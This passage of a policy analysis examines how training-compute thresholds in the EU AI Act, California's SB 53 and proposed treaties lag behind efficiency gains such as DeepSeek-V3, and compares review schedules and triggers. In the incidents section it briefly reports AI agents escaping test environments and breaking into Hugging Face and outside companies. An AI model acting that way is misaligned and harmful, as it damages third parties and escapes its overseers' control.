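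Out-Law thought raising the threshold would suit the politics of the time. The American vice president, JD Vance, had called European AI rules paralysing, Mario Draghi had blamed them in a report for holding back innovation, and the Commission's president had promised to cut red tape. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to relieve local firms, probably including Mistral, the leading French developer. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists Mistral's Large 2 among the models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25, alongside OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

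*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to speed up the legal act needed to raise the threshold to 10^26, because the existing threshold would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. The proposed threshold is about 70 times the 1.4 × 10^24 that the comparison between V3 and Llama would have suggested.

The independent experts who had drafted the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice also called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Their statement, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explained that they had written the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They thought 10^25 might have been right when the Act passed and covered a handful of models. The Act defines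 systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models, so a threshold that covers dozens of others no longer fits the definition. But a tenfold increase would have put V3 a factor of 30 below the threshold instead of a factor of 3, although the Commission can still designate such a model individually.

The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 left the matter open. They restated the 10^25 threshold, drawing on advice from experts at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The guidelines only interpret the Act, so they could not have changed a figure written into it. But after a public consultation, the Commission did raise a figure it had set itself, the compute threshold that helps to identify general-purpose models, from its original proposal to 10^23 FLOP. It did so on the grounds that the models below 10^23 in its list of examples were academic or non-profit research projects.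 The change took 87 days from the start of the consultation to publication.

According to Bertuzzi, the Commission planned to brief member states on the 10^25 threshold at a meeting on 18 September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital law. On 10 October the Joint Research Centre published the outside experts' advice, including the call for regular reviews, in Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

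In February 2026, an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note put the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. If these are the criteria for designating individual models, the Commission was prioritizing the compute threshold and postponing work on the criteria it could use to designate an efficient model below it. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

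The EU then amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but did not change the threshold. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, as of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 and marks no amendment. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine developers on the basis of this threshold, which its spokesperson had said should change.

### How fast each regime could have moved

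The Commission can change the European threshold by delegated act, which is legislation it adopts itself under powers granted in the AI Act. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements as an example of a relevant development. The Commission's questions and answers use the weaker word "may".

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both say early that they will not object. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. A new threshold therefore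 takes about four months from draft to legal force, or about seven with an extension. Some EU laws, such as the one on food labelling, allow a delegated act to apply at once in urgent cases and to lapse if Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act has no such procedure for its threshold.

Even the ordinary procedure would have been fast enough in 2025. If the Commission had adopted a new figure on the day Nvidia's shares fell, the figure could have applied from 27 April, or from 27 July with an extension, both before the European duties began. Without an extension, the Commission could have adopted it as late as the beginning of May and still met France's deadline of 2 August.

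California nearly had a similarly fast procedure. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill as it stood in July 2025 would have let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers it covered, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. California's general rules for regulations require 45 days of public comment and then allow 30 working days for legal review, or roughly three months in total.

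Legislators had removed this power by September, and the committee's later analysis lists the deletion among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and send the Legislature its recommendations each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only a new law can change the threshold. A legislative committee normally has to wait 30 days before hearing a new bill, and an ordinary law takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after its enactment. A law can take effect immediately if it passes both houses with a two-thirds vote. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature.

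Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology". The law he signed a year later sets a threshold that regulators cannot change.

The deleted power would have been of limited use against an efficient newcomer, because its purpose was to keep the law aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that developers with fewer resources, or developers well behind the frontier, could also create catastrophic risks, the July bill allowed only a report to the Legislature with a proposal. Covering those developers would have required new legislation. Falling compute requirements give capabilities to such developers, so the most likely reason for an urgent change was one that only the Legislature could act on.

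Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the same week that Newsom signed SB 53. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which requires the approval of both houses and, unless they override a veto, the president. The sponsors had some reason to leave the decision to Congress, since a lower threshold would expose more developers to a ban on release and to fines of at least $1 million a day.

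| Regime | Who sets a new figure | Minimum time | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | No waiting period in the order | New figure applies |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 months from adoption, less if Parliament and Council both waive the wait; 6 months if either extends it | New figure applies |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Attorney General | About 3 months, on a yearly cycle | New figure applies |
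| SB 53 as enacted | California Legislature | About 1 month with a two-thirds vote, otherwise about 4 | Old figure stays |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | No fixed minimum | Old figure stays |

What happens when legislators don't act probably matters more than the minimum time a change takes, though a determined legislature could in theory act faster than the European Commission. The Commission's new figure takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council musters a majority against it, whereas the old figure stays in place if the California Legislature or Congress is too busy or divided to change it. A sudden efficiency gain is likely to divide legislators, since the early evidence will be disputed and the developers it affects will lobby against a lower threshold.

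### Why nobody revised a threshold

Officials may have left the thresholds alone because they looked at V3 and correctly saw no break in the trend. That judgment has decent support. V3 looks ordinary when measured against GPT-4, and Rhodium Group, like Amodei, expected developers elsewhere to use the new methods to build bigger models. On this view, an emergency cut to the thresholds would have been a mistake.

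No regulator is on record as having concluded that DeepSeek's efficiency gain was an ordinary advance. The Commission's spokesperson said nearly the opposite, that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute and that the threshold should change over time. If the Commission had checked the claim and found an ordinary advance, it would probably have published an estimate of the gain, or at least a reason for waiting. California's legislators chose to regulate the richest companies, but they could have done so without any view on efficiency.

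The other explanation is that nobody had both a duty to decide and a quick way to do it. This fits the United States well. After 20 January 2025 there was no federal reporting threshold to revise and no official in charge of one, and California had no law until September. Authorities used quick powers where they had them. The American government restricted H20 sales 104 days after V3's release by informing one company. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data on 30 January, ten days after R1's release. These cases make it hard to blame the inaction on a general reluctance to respond to DeepSeek. They don't prove that officials would have used a quick power over thresholds, because controlling chips and protecting personal data were already established policies.

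The European Commission went 578 days without setting a new compute threshold. Slow procedure cannot explain this, because the Commission had the power to change the threshold, a procedure that could finish within months, and a duty to act when necessary. But the AI Act sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether a change is necessary and names no event that would oblige it to consider the question, so it could postpone the decision indefinitely. France asked for an answer by 2 August 2025 and could do nothing when the date passed.

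Other pressures, which a faster procedure would not have removed, made postponement attractive. France, Germany and the code's drafters wanted a higher threshold, while DeepSeek's efficiency was a reason for a lower one, so any new figure would have disappointed somebody. LexisNexis called the Commission under-resourced in February 2025, and Bertuzzi described a tension between adapting the rules and keeping the law predictable for companies.

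Europe's inaction is thus better explained by the lack of a duty to decide, and the United States' by the lack of power to act. Neither explanation shows that the outcome was wrong for V3, since a careful review in early 2025 might well have left the European threshold at 10^25. But a review would have produced an estimate of the efficiency gain and a stated reason for keeping the threshold, which the Commission could have checked against DeepSeek's next models.

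## What schedules and periodic reviews allow before the next adjustment

No government lowered its compute threshold after DeepSeek-V3, and none of the American or European laws contains a schedule for lowering it. If a future law or treaty adopted a schedule or a yearly review, a sudden efficiency gain would still open a gap until the next adjustment. Simple arithmetic gives the gap's size and duration.

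### Measuring the overshoot

For a threshold that changes over time, the overshoot is:

O(t) = T(t) × A(t) / T(0)

T(0) is the original threshold, T(t) is the threshold at time t, and A(t) is the factor by which efficiency has grown since the start, so A(0) = 1. An overshoot of 1 means the threshold still permits what it was meant to permit. At 10, developers can lawfully reach what would once have taken ten times as much compute as the original threshold. Below 1, the rule is stricter than planned.

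Steady progress alone can produce a large overshoot. The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If efficiency has grown 3× a year since then, after 26 months the threshold is about 11 times too high for anyone who wants it to track a fixed capability.

To see the effect of a sudden gain, suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and its drafters expect efficiency to grow 3× a year. Two months later, a developer finds a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold, while ordinary progress continues at 3× a year. The table compares a cap that falls smoothly by a factor of three each year with a flat cap that an authority corrects in full every twelve months.

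| Month | Cap under the schedule (FLOP) | Overshoot | Cap under yearly review (FLOP) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 2, before the step | 8.3 × 10^23 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| 2, after the step | 8.3 × 10^23 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 6 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 17 |
| 9 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 23 |
| 12, before the review | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 30 |
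| 12, after the review | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1 |
| 18 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 |

Under the schedule, the overshoot jumps to 10 and stays there, because the schedule offsets only the usual trend. If all further progress stopped, the cap, which falls by a factor of 3 each year, would offset the jump in about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). If progress only slowed to 2× a year, this would take 5.7 years.

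Under the yearly review, the overshoot is worse at first but ends. Just before the review, a developer can train a model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods, almost as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The table also assumes that the new cap applies at once. If it took four months to become law, as a new European threshold would, the overshoot would reach 43 before the cap applied. A treaty could combine the two approaches, which would hold the overshoot at 10 for ten months and then bring it back to 1.

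The example assumes the step is equally large at every scale, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this pattern, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. Once the quality of the algorithms, A, exceeds the available compute, T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows too.

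If efficiency works even partly like this, a low cap reduces the gain from a breakthrough, and an improvement that frontier developers measure as tenfold might be much smaller at 10^24 FLOP. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used about a million times less compute than that, so nobody should rely on this effect when setting a cap.

### Counting the same gain twice

An authority with a decline schedule has already corrected for part of any efficiency gain. In the example, efficiency has grown 30× after twelve months and the schedule has lowered the cap 3×, so the cap needs only a further tenfold cut. If reviewers applied the full factor of 30 to the lowered cap, the new cap would be 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. That is three times stricter than intended and almost as low as the level at which the MIRI draft treaty begins monitoring.

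The usual estimate of efficiency gains, 3× a year, is a less obvious source of double counting because researchers fit it to data from 2012 to 2023, which already include the invention of the transformer. Using their own experiments and published estimates, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over that period at 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352×, and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gains come to about 2.6× over eleven years, or roughly 9% a year.

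These figures rest on a long extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls heroic, and they leave a 6.5-fold gap to the usual estimate for the same period. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77× for the amounts of compute in use in 2017, and the rest of its 352× came as developers built larger models. Even the 2017 figure is ten times the 7.2× quoted earlier for the same invention, which shows how uncertain the size of a step can remain years later. Still, if a few large steps produced most of the trend, a schedule based on that trend already makes some allowance for future steps.

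Suppose ordinary progress is 2× a year and a tenfold step comes every 5.7 years, for an average of 3× a year. A schedule that assumes 3× a year would run ahead of progress in years without a step. After three such years the overshoot would be 0.3, and a tenfold step would raise it only to 3. If the authority also made an emergency cut for every step, it would correct for the steps twice, and the cap would become stricter than intended by a further factor of 1.5 each year. An authority that plans to hold early reviews should therefore base its schedule on the slower progress between steps.

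It should also reserve early reviews for gains well above the trend. *Muon* (2025) tests a newer method of adjusting a model's parameters, which reached the same accuracy as the standard method with about half the compute. That is an ordinary gain. At the trend of 3× a year, normal progress halves the compute needed in less than eight months, so the schedule would cover it. V3 is harder to place because it was well ahead of the trend compared with Llama but slightly behind it compared with GPT-4.

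Reviewers can't calculate the total efficiency gain by multiplying the separate gains that developers announce. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the total gain was 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×.

An apparent step in efficiency may also just reflect which models are compared. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. That difference between two models doesn't show that the whole field became five times more efficient in a month. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on a broad knowledge test. Even after these adjustments, models near the top of the efficiency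 range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some of that spread probably comes from models tuned for particular tasks.

### What developers can do in the gap

V3's pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips, so DeepSeek could have completed five such runs in the ten months between the step and the review in the example. A run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about 16.5 days on the same cluster, which leaves time for 18 runs, all of them legal.

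The inventor of the new method can start using it at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can put better training algorithms directly into their next pre-training run. The inventor may even have trained a model with the method before the authority hears of it. DeepSeek, for example, had already trained V3 when it published the model's results.

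Competitors first have to copy the method, and the known cases suggest this takes from a few months to more than a year. R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1, whose methods OpenAI had not published. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released thirteen months after V3, as using a V3-style attention mechanism. It lists Z.ai's GLM-5, released two weeks after Kimi K2.5, as using a newer DeepSeek method. In August 2026 the *A.X K2 Technical Report* described a South Korean model with slightly more total parameters than V3, 33 billion of them active, trained on 8.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of V3's training compute. Release dates give only an upper limit on copying time, because these developers may have mastered the techniques much earlier.

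Parts of the method behind DeepSeek-V3 were public long before its release. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek published its approach to mixture-of-experts models in January 2024, and Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, traces latent attention to DeepSeek-V2. A well-informed competitor could have started adopting these techniques almost a year before the market reacted.

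Other parts were harder to copy. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) lists what DeepSeek withheld, including its training datasets, its fine-tuning code and details of its training on human feedback. Developers also need engineers who can keep thousands of chips busy, a skill they can't get just by reading a technical report. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of the same compute as others, at least with smaller models. Differences that large would not last if everybody could quickly adopt the best methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that secrecy could considerably slow smaller developers, although they would eventually catch up as long as some progress is shared.

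Data may be the largest obstacle for developers trying to match another lab's efficiency gains. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains come from better data rather than better algorithms, and data is harder to copy than a published formula. But developers can use a released model to generate training text. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which learned from a larger model and kept 97% of that model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Because DeepSeek published V3's parameters, other developers can train on its output as well as copy its design.

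With a yearly review, a rival that needs four months to copy the new method has six months left to use it, enough for 11 runs at the cap on a cluster like DeepSeek's. A newcomer that needs more than a year to copy it is too late. With only a schedule, the gap never closes, so the newcomer can use it too. A yearly review therefore leaves the gap open mainly to the inventor and its closest rivals, who are also the developers most likely to build something dangerous with the extra capability.

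### Starting with a lower threshold

Lawmakers could avoid some emergencies by setting the threshold well below the level that worries them. Heim and Koessler say a threshold below the frontier creates a large "margin of safety" but is also the most likely to burden developers of harmless models. A tenfold margin would absorb the tenfold step in the example. But if the threshold stayed fixed, ordinary progress would use up the margin even without a step, in 2.1 years at 3× a year and in less than seven months at 60× a year.

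MIRI chose this approach for its draft treaty. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the main reason, which is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligent AI or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws don't settle the question. These formulas use training compute to predict how well a model guesses text, which is hard to translate into real abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI also thinks that current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

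Efficiency gains are a secondary reason to leave a margin in the cap. MIRI expected the treaty to take effect one or two years after the drafters chose their figures. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a model trained at the cap when the treaty took effect would match one that needed 3 to 9 times as much compute when the figures were chosen, and MIRI suspected that the true rate was faster. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, the factor would be 10 to 100, so the delay alone could use up a large margin before the treaty begins.

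Other considerations favoured a higher cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to detect than one of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI gave this difference little weight, partly because a cluster of 16 H100 chips, too small to require monitoring, would need 730 days to reach the cap at full rated speed, and nearly six years at the speed of V3's training. MIRI also accepts that too low a cap would forgo a great deal of value, and it wants to prevent superintelligence rather than every improvement on current models. It recommends staying below the frontier only because it can't say how far above it the danger begins.

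In the example, covering both the tenfold step and a year of ordinary progress would take a margin of 30, and the cap would have to start at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the lower cap would ban runs costing little more than $33,000. This would restrict university groups and small companies from the first day, whether or not a breakthrough ever came.

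A margin also often serves several purposes at once. MIRI needs one because the dangerous level is unknown. Heim and Koessler suggest a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements made after pre-training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a substantial margin because capability tests are imprecise. If a treaty relied on a single factor of ten for all three purposes, a tenfold efficiency gain would use up the entire margin.

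The MIRI draft would add further protection by allowing developers to use only algorithms from before the agreement in monitored training runs. If inspectors could enforce this, A would stay close to 1 for those runs, and a new discovery would not raise the overshoot. The rule depends on restricting research. Barnett thinks governments would need some form of research restriction to restrain AI for more than a few months.

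### More frequent reviews and steeper schedules

Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. Reviewing that often shortens the gap much more than it lowers the overshoot. If the tenfold step comes the day after a review, the overshoot reaches 30 with yearly reviews, 17 with half-yearly ones and 12 with two-monthly ones. One cluster like DeepSeek's could finish 22 runs at the cap before the next yearly review, but only 3 before the next two-monthly one.

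Such frequent reviews would usually have little to correct. At 3× a year, two months of progress is a factor of 1.2, which is well within the error of any current measurement. If reviewers had to publish a new threshold every time, they would often be reacting to noise, and developers would struggle to plan training runs. Legal procedures also take longer than two months, at least in the EU. It is better to check the evidence often and change the threshold only when the difference is clear. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting it when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous best, which is already close to an early review.

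A steeper schedule needs no meetings, but whoever sets it has to guess the rate. Epoch AI's 80% confidence range is 2× to 50× a year. MIRI expects about 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×. If a schedule lowers the example's cap by 10× a year while progress is really 3×, the overshoot after the step is 8, and it doesn't return to 1 until almost two years after the cap was set. If no step comes, the cap is about eleven times stricter than intended after two years. A steep schedule helps most when the step comes late, because it has already built up a reserve, but each year without a step pushes the cap further below its intended level.

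Efficiency might also improve more slowly under a cap than it has in the past because, as Barnett points out, researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A schedule based on years without a cap could then tighten too fast. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because defences against misuse may improve in the meantime.

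They mention another automatic rule, which would keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. Such a threshold would follow spending rather than efficiency. After a breakthrough it would stay where it was, or rise if developers built larger models, so the rule is unsuitable for a cap.

### When an early review is worth the trouble

The table applies these options to the example, with the tenfold step in month 2 in every case. It measures overshoot against the intended cap of 10^24 FLOP, even for the option whose cap starts lower. With the early review, the new cap is assumed to apply three months after the step.

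| Arrangement | Highest overshoot in the first year | Months above 5× in the first year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cap, yearly review | 30 | 10 | Many lawful runs before the correction |
| Flat cap, review every 3 months | 13 | 1, or up to 3 with unlucky timing | Constant work and decisions on weak evidence |
| Schedule of 3× a year | 10 | 10, and it continues | The step is never corrected |
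| Schedule of 10× a year | 8 | 5 | A cap that soon becomes far too strict if no step comes |
| Flat cap starting at 10^23, yearly review | 3 | 0 | A ban on runs between 10^23 and 10^24 from the start |
| Schedule of 3× a year plus an early review | 10 | 3 | A standing procedure and the risk of false alarms |

An early review saves the time between its own decision and the next scheduled one. In the example, that is seven months, enough time for 12 runs at the cap on a cluster like DeepSeek's. If the gain came in month 11, a three-month early review would finish after the regular one and save no time. An early review is also unnecessary if the remaining margin covers the gain. If developers can use the new method before an early review ends, the authority may need a provisional threshold.

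A late correction does more damage under a cap than under a reporting threshold. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, states may be unable to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. Lowering the cap unnecessarily also does harm, but the authority can reverse it at the next review. This is a good reason to accept some false alarms under a cap, though governments may stop complying if there are too many.

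Uncertainty about the trend matters less when the gain appears quickly. In the example, total efficiency grows 12× in two months. Even if the normal rate were 50× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, two months would account for less than a doubling, leaving more than a sixfold gain unexplained. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, the same uncertainty is too large to support any conclusion. Reviewers therefore need a comparison model that is recent as well as efficient.

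## Deciding when to call an early review

An early review needs a trigger, an event that requires the authority to reconsider its threshold before the next scheduled date. After DeepSeek-V3, the European Commission had the power to change its threshold but was never required to decide whether to use it, because the AI Act specifies no such event. A trigger starts a review but doesn't change the threshold, so a false alarm takes up staff time and unsettles developers for a while. Missing a real efficiency gain can do far more harm, especially under a cap.

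*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait. A trigger sets in advance how much evidence is enough to start an early review.

The table compares six triggers and gives the date each would have fired for V3. Al Ramiah and colleagues have proposed a trigger close to the capability match. EU law provides for expert alerts, but these alerts concern single models. The other four are hypothetical adaptations of procedures that exist for other purposes.

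| Trigger | Who sees it first | Would it have fired for V3? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability match: a model below the threshold equals models above it | The developer, then anyone who can test the model | Yes, on 26 December 2024 at 10^25; no at 10^26 |
| Reproduced claim: others confirm a published efficiency gain | Competing developers | Yes, but only around 11 July 2025 |
| Expert alert | The expert panel | No, the EU had no panel yet |
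| Serious incident with a model below the threshold | The developer or the victim | No |
| Developer's report of a large gain | The developer | Possibly, by 30 October 2024 |
| Request by a government | The government that asks | Yes, on 20 January 2025, but for other reasons |

### Evidence that outsiders can check

A regulator most needs to know whether developers can now reach a worrying level of capability without crossing the threshold, and a capability match measures that. DeepSeek's V3 was below the European threshold but performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which was above it. DeepSeek released the model and its test scores together, so a capability-match trigger would have fired that day. An authority that distrusted the scores could have downloaded V3 and repeated the tests within weeks.

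The trigger could not have worked at 10^26, because no developer had confirmed training a model that large. Even in mid-2026, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A threshold above the largest existing training runs needs a different reference, such as a fixed score on tests of dangerous capabilities. Under a cap, the authority could use models that developers trained before the treaty as the reference.

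The main weakness of a capability match is that ordinary progress also triggers it. In September 2024, Alibaba released its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on 18 trillion tokens, and reported that it was competitive with Llama 3.1 405B. By the rule of thumb, training it took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the trigger would have fired three months before V3. Measured against Qwen instead of Llama, V3's saving falls from 11× to about 2.4×. At a trend of 3× a year, three months of progress accounts for a factor of 1.3, which leaves a gain of about 1.8× (somewhat more allowing for V3's higher scores), too little to justify an emergency.

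An authority should therefore respond to a match with a quick calculation that corrects for the trend, and open a full review only if a large gain remains. The dispute about the trend matters less over such a short period. MIRI reran its analysis of catch-up progress without the models whose compute it was least sure of and still found progress of 44× a year. At that rate, three months of progress would amount to 2.6×, which is more than V3's lead over Qwen.

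Waiting until somebody has reproduced an efficiency claim protects better against invented figures, but it takes much longer. Repeating V3's pre-training on a cluster like DeepSeek's would have taken nearly two months and cost over $5 million. The nearest thing to a reproduction was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released on 11 July 2025, 197 days after V3. It used a close variant of V3's architecture, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. An early review that waited for it would have saved little time over a yearly one. The consistency checks on chip-hours and FLOP take an afternoon and are good enough to start a review.

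Some gains also come without a method that others could reproduce. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two model families from 2023. Gopher matched their scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it divided that compute between model size and data in an outdated way. The commenter found no algorithm in DeepMind's paper that would obviously explain the difference. One test is weak evidence, but it suggests that careful choice of data can improve efficiency as much as a well-known algorithmic advance. Developers rarely describe their data in enough detail for others to copy it.

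### Alerts, incidents and requests

Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission may then request information from the developer, evaluate the model and designate it as a systemic-risk model, even if its training compute was below 10^25 floating-point operations.

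The experts can act on capability alone, which makes this trigger useful when compute figures are missing. They can also dismiss a misleading headline. But they depend on public information unless the Commission shares what it knows, and they may disagree or take months to agree. Each alert also concerns only one model, and nothing in Article 90 makes the Commission reconsider the threshold, even after repeated alerts about models below it. A small amendment could treat an alert about a model below 10^25 FLOP as a request for an early review.

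The procedure came too late for V3. The Commission adopted the rules for setting up the panel in March 2025, and Article 90 has applied only since August 2026. If a panel had existed, it could have pointed out in January 2025 that V3 matched Llama.

A serious incident is the clearest sign that a model can do harm, but it comes only after the harm is done. It is also weak evidence about efficiency, since it may result from careless testing or from tools attached to the model. The developer isn't always the first to know. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

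V3 caused no publicly known incident of this kind, but if it had, California's current law would not have required DeepSeek to report it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the reporting duty applies only to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. The threshold therefore excludes some of the incident reports that could show it is too high. An incident trigger only works if developers whose models are well below the threshold under review must also report incidents.

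California has already held something like an early review in response to incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered new safety recommendations after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked outside companies. He signed the order on 18 September, 64 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and released the experts' report two months later. The state's first regular assessment under SB 53 is not due until 1 January 2027. A government can evidently act ahead of schedule when the public is alarmed, but the alarm in this case was not about compute thresholds.

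A government's request could trigger an early review without any technical event. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, any member state can propose changes to the lists of controlled chemicals. Members first changed the lists in November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents after a 2018 poisoning in England. In a compute treaty, this right would protect a state that suspects a rival of hiding an efficiency gain. But a state whose own developers made the gain has a strong incentive to stay silent, and other states may request reviews to pursue commercial interests.

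France's paper of 20 January 2025 would have set off a trigger of this kind only 25 days after V3's release, but for a reason unrelated to DeepSeek's efficiency. A treaty could require the requesting state to submit evidence, such as test results, and let the technical body reject requests without any.

### Reports from developers

The developer is the first to know about an efficiency gain, because it tests new methods on small models before committing to a large run. DeepSeek's figures imply that training V3 took about 57 days if the stages ran one after another on its 2,048 chips. On that assumption, training began by 30 October 2024, eight weeks before the release. A duty to report a large gain before using it in a major run would therefore have given an authority at least eight weeks' notice of the release.

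DeepSeek might still have reported nothing. It had said that its previous model, V2, cost 42.5% less to train than an earlier DeepSeek model, a gain of about 1.7×. A company that improves its methods step by step may never see a jump in its own records, even if outsiders see one when they compare its latest model with Meta's. American and European law also could not easily bind a Chinese developer before it offered the model in those markets.

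No current law imposes such a duty, although several proposals come near it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has the most detailed discussion. It describes two federal bills from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those from internal use, and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have been shown to be able to materially speed up AI research. Under both, the government would learn about dangerous models, but neither would require a developer to report how much compute it now needs for a given capability.

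Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily publish more about the science of AI progress, including how training compute relates to capability. They would reserve legal mandates for risk management. They consider the commercial objections manageable, since leading companies in America and China probably know most of the general facts already. But they say that breakthroughs foreign competitors lack may be unsuitable for publication. A large secret efficiency gain is such a breakthrough, so voluntary publication would fail when a threshold most needs revising. A confidential report seems a better solution, and Fist and colleagues themselves suggest that sensitive information could go to the government alone.

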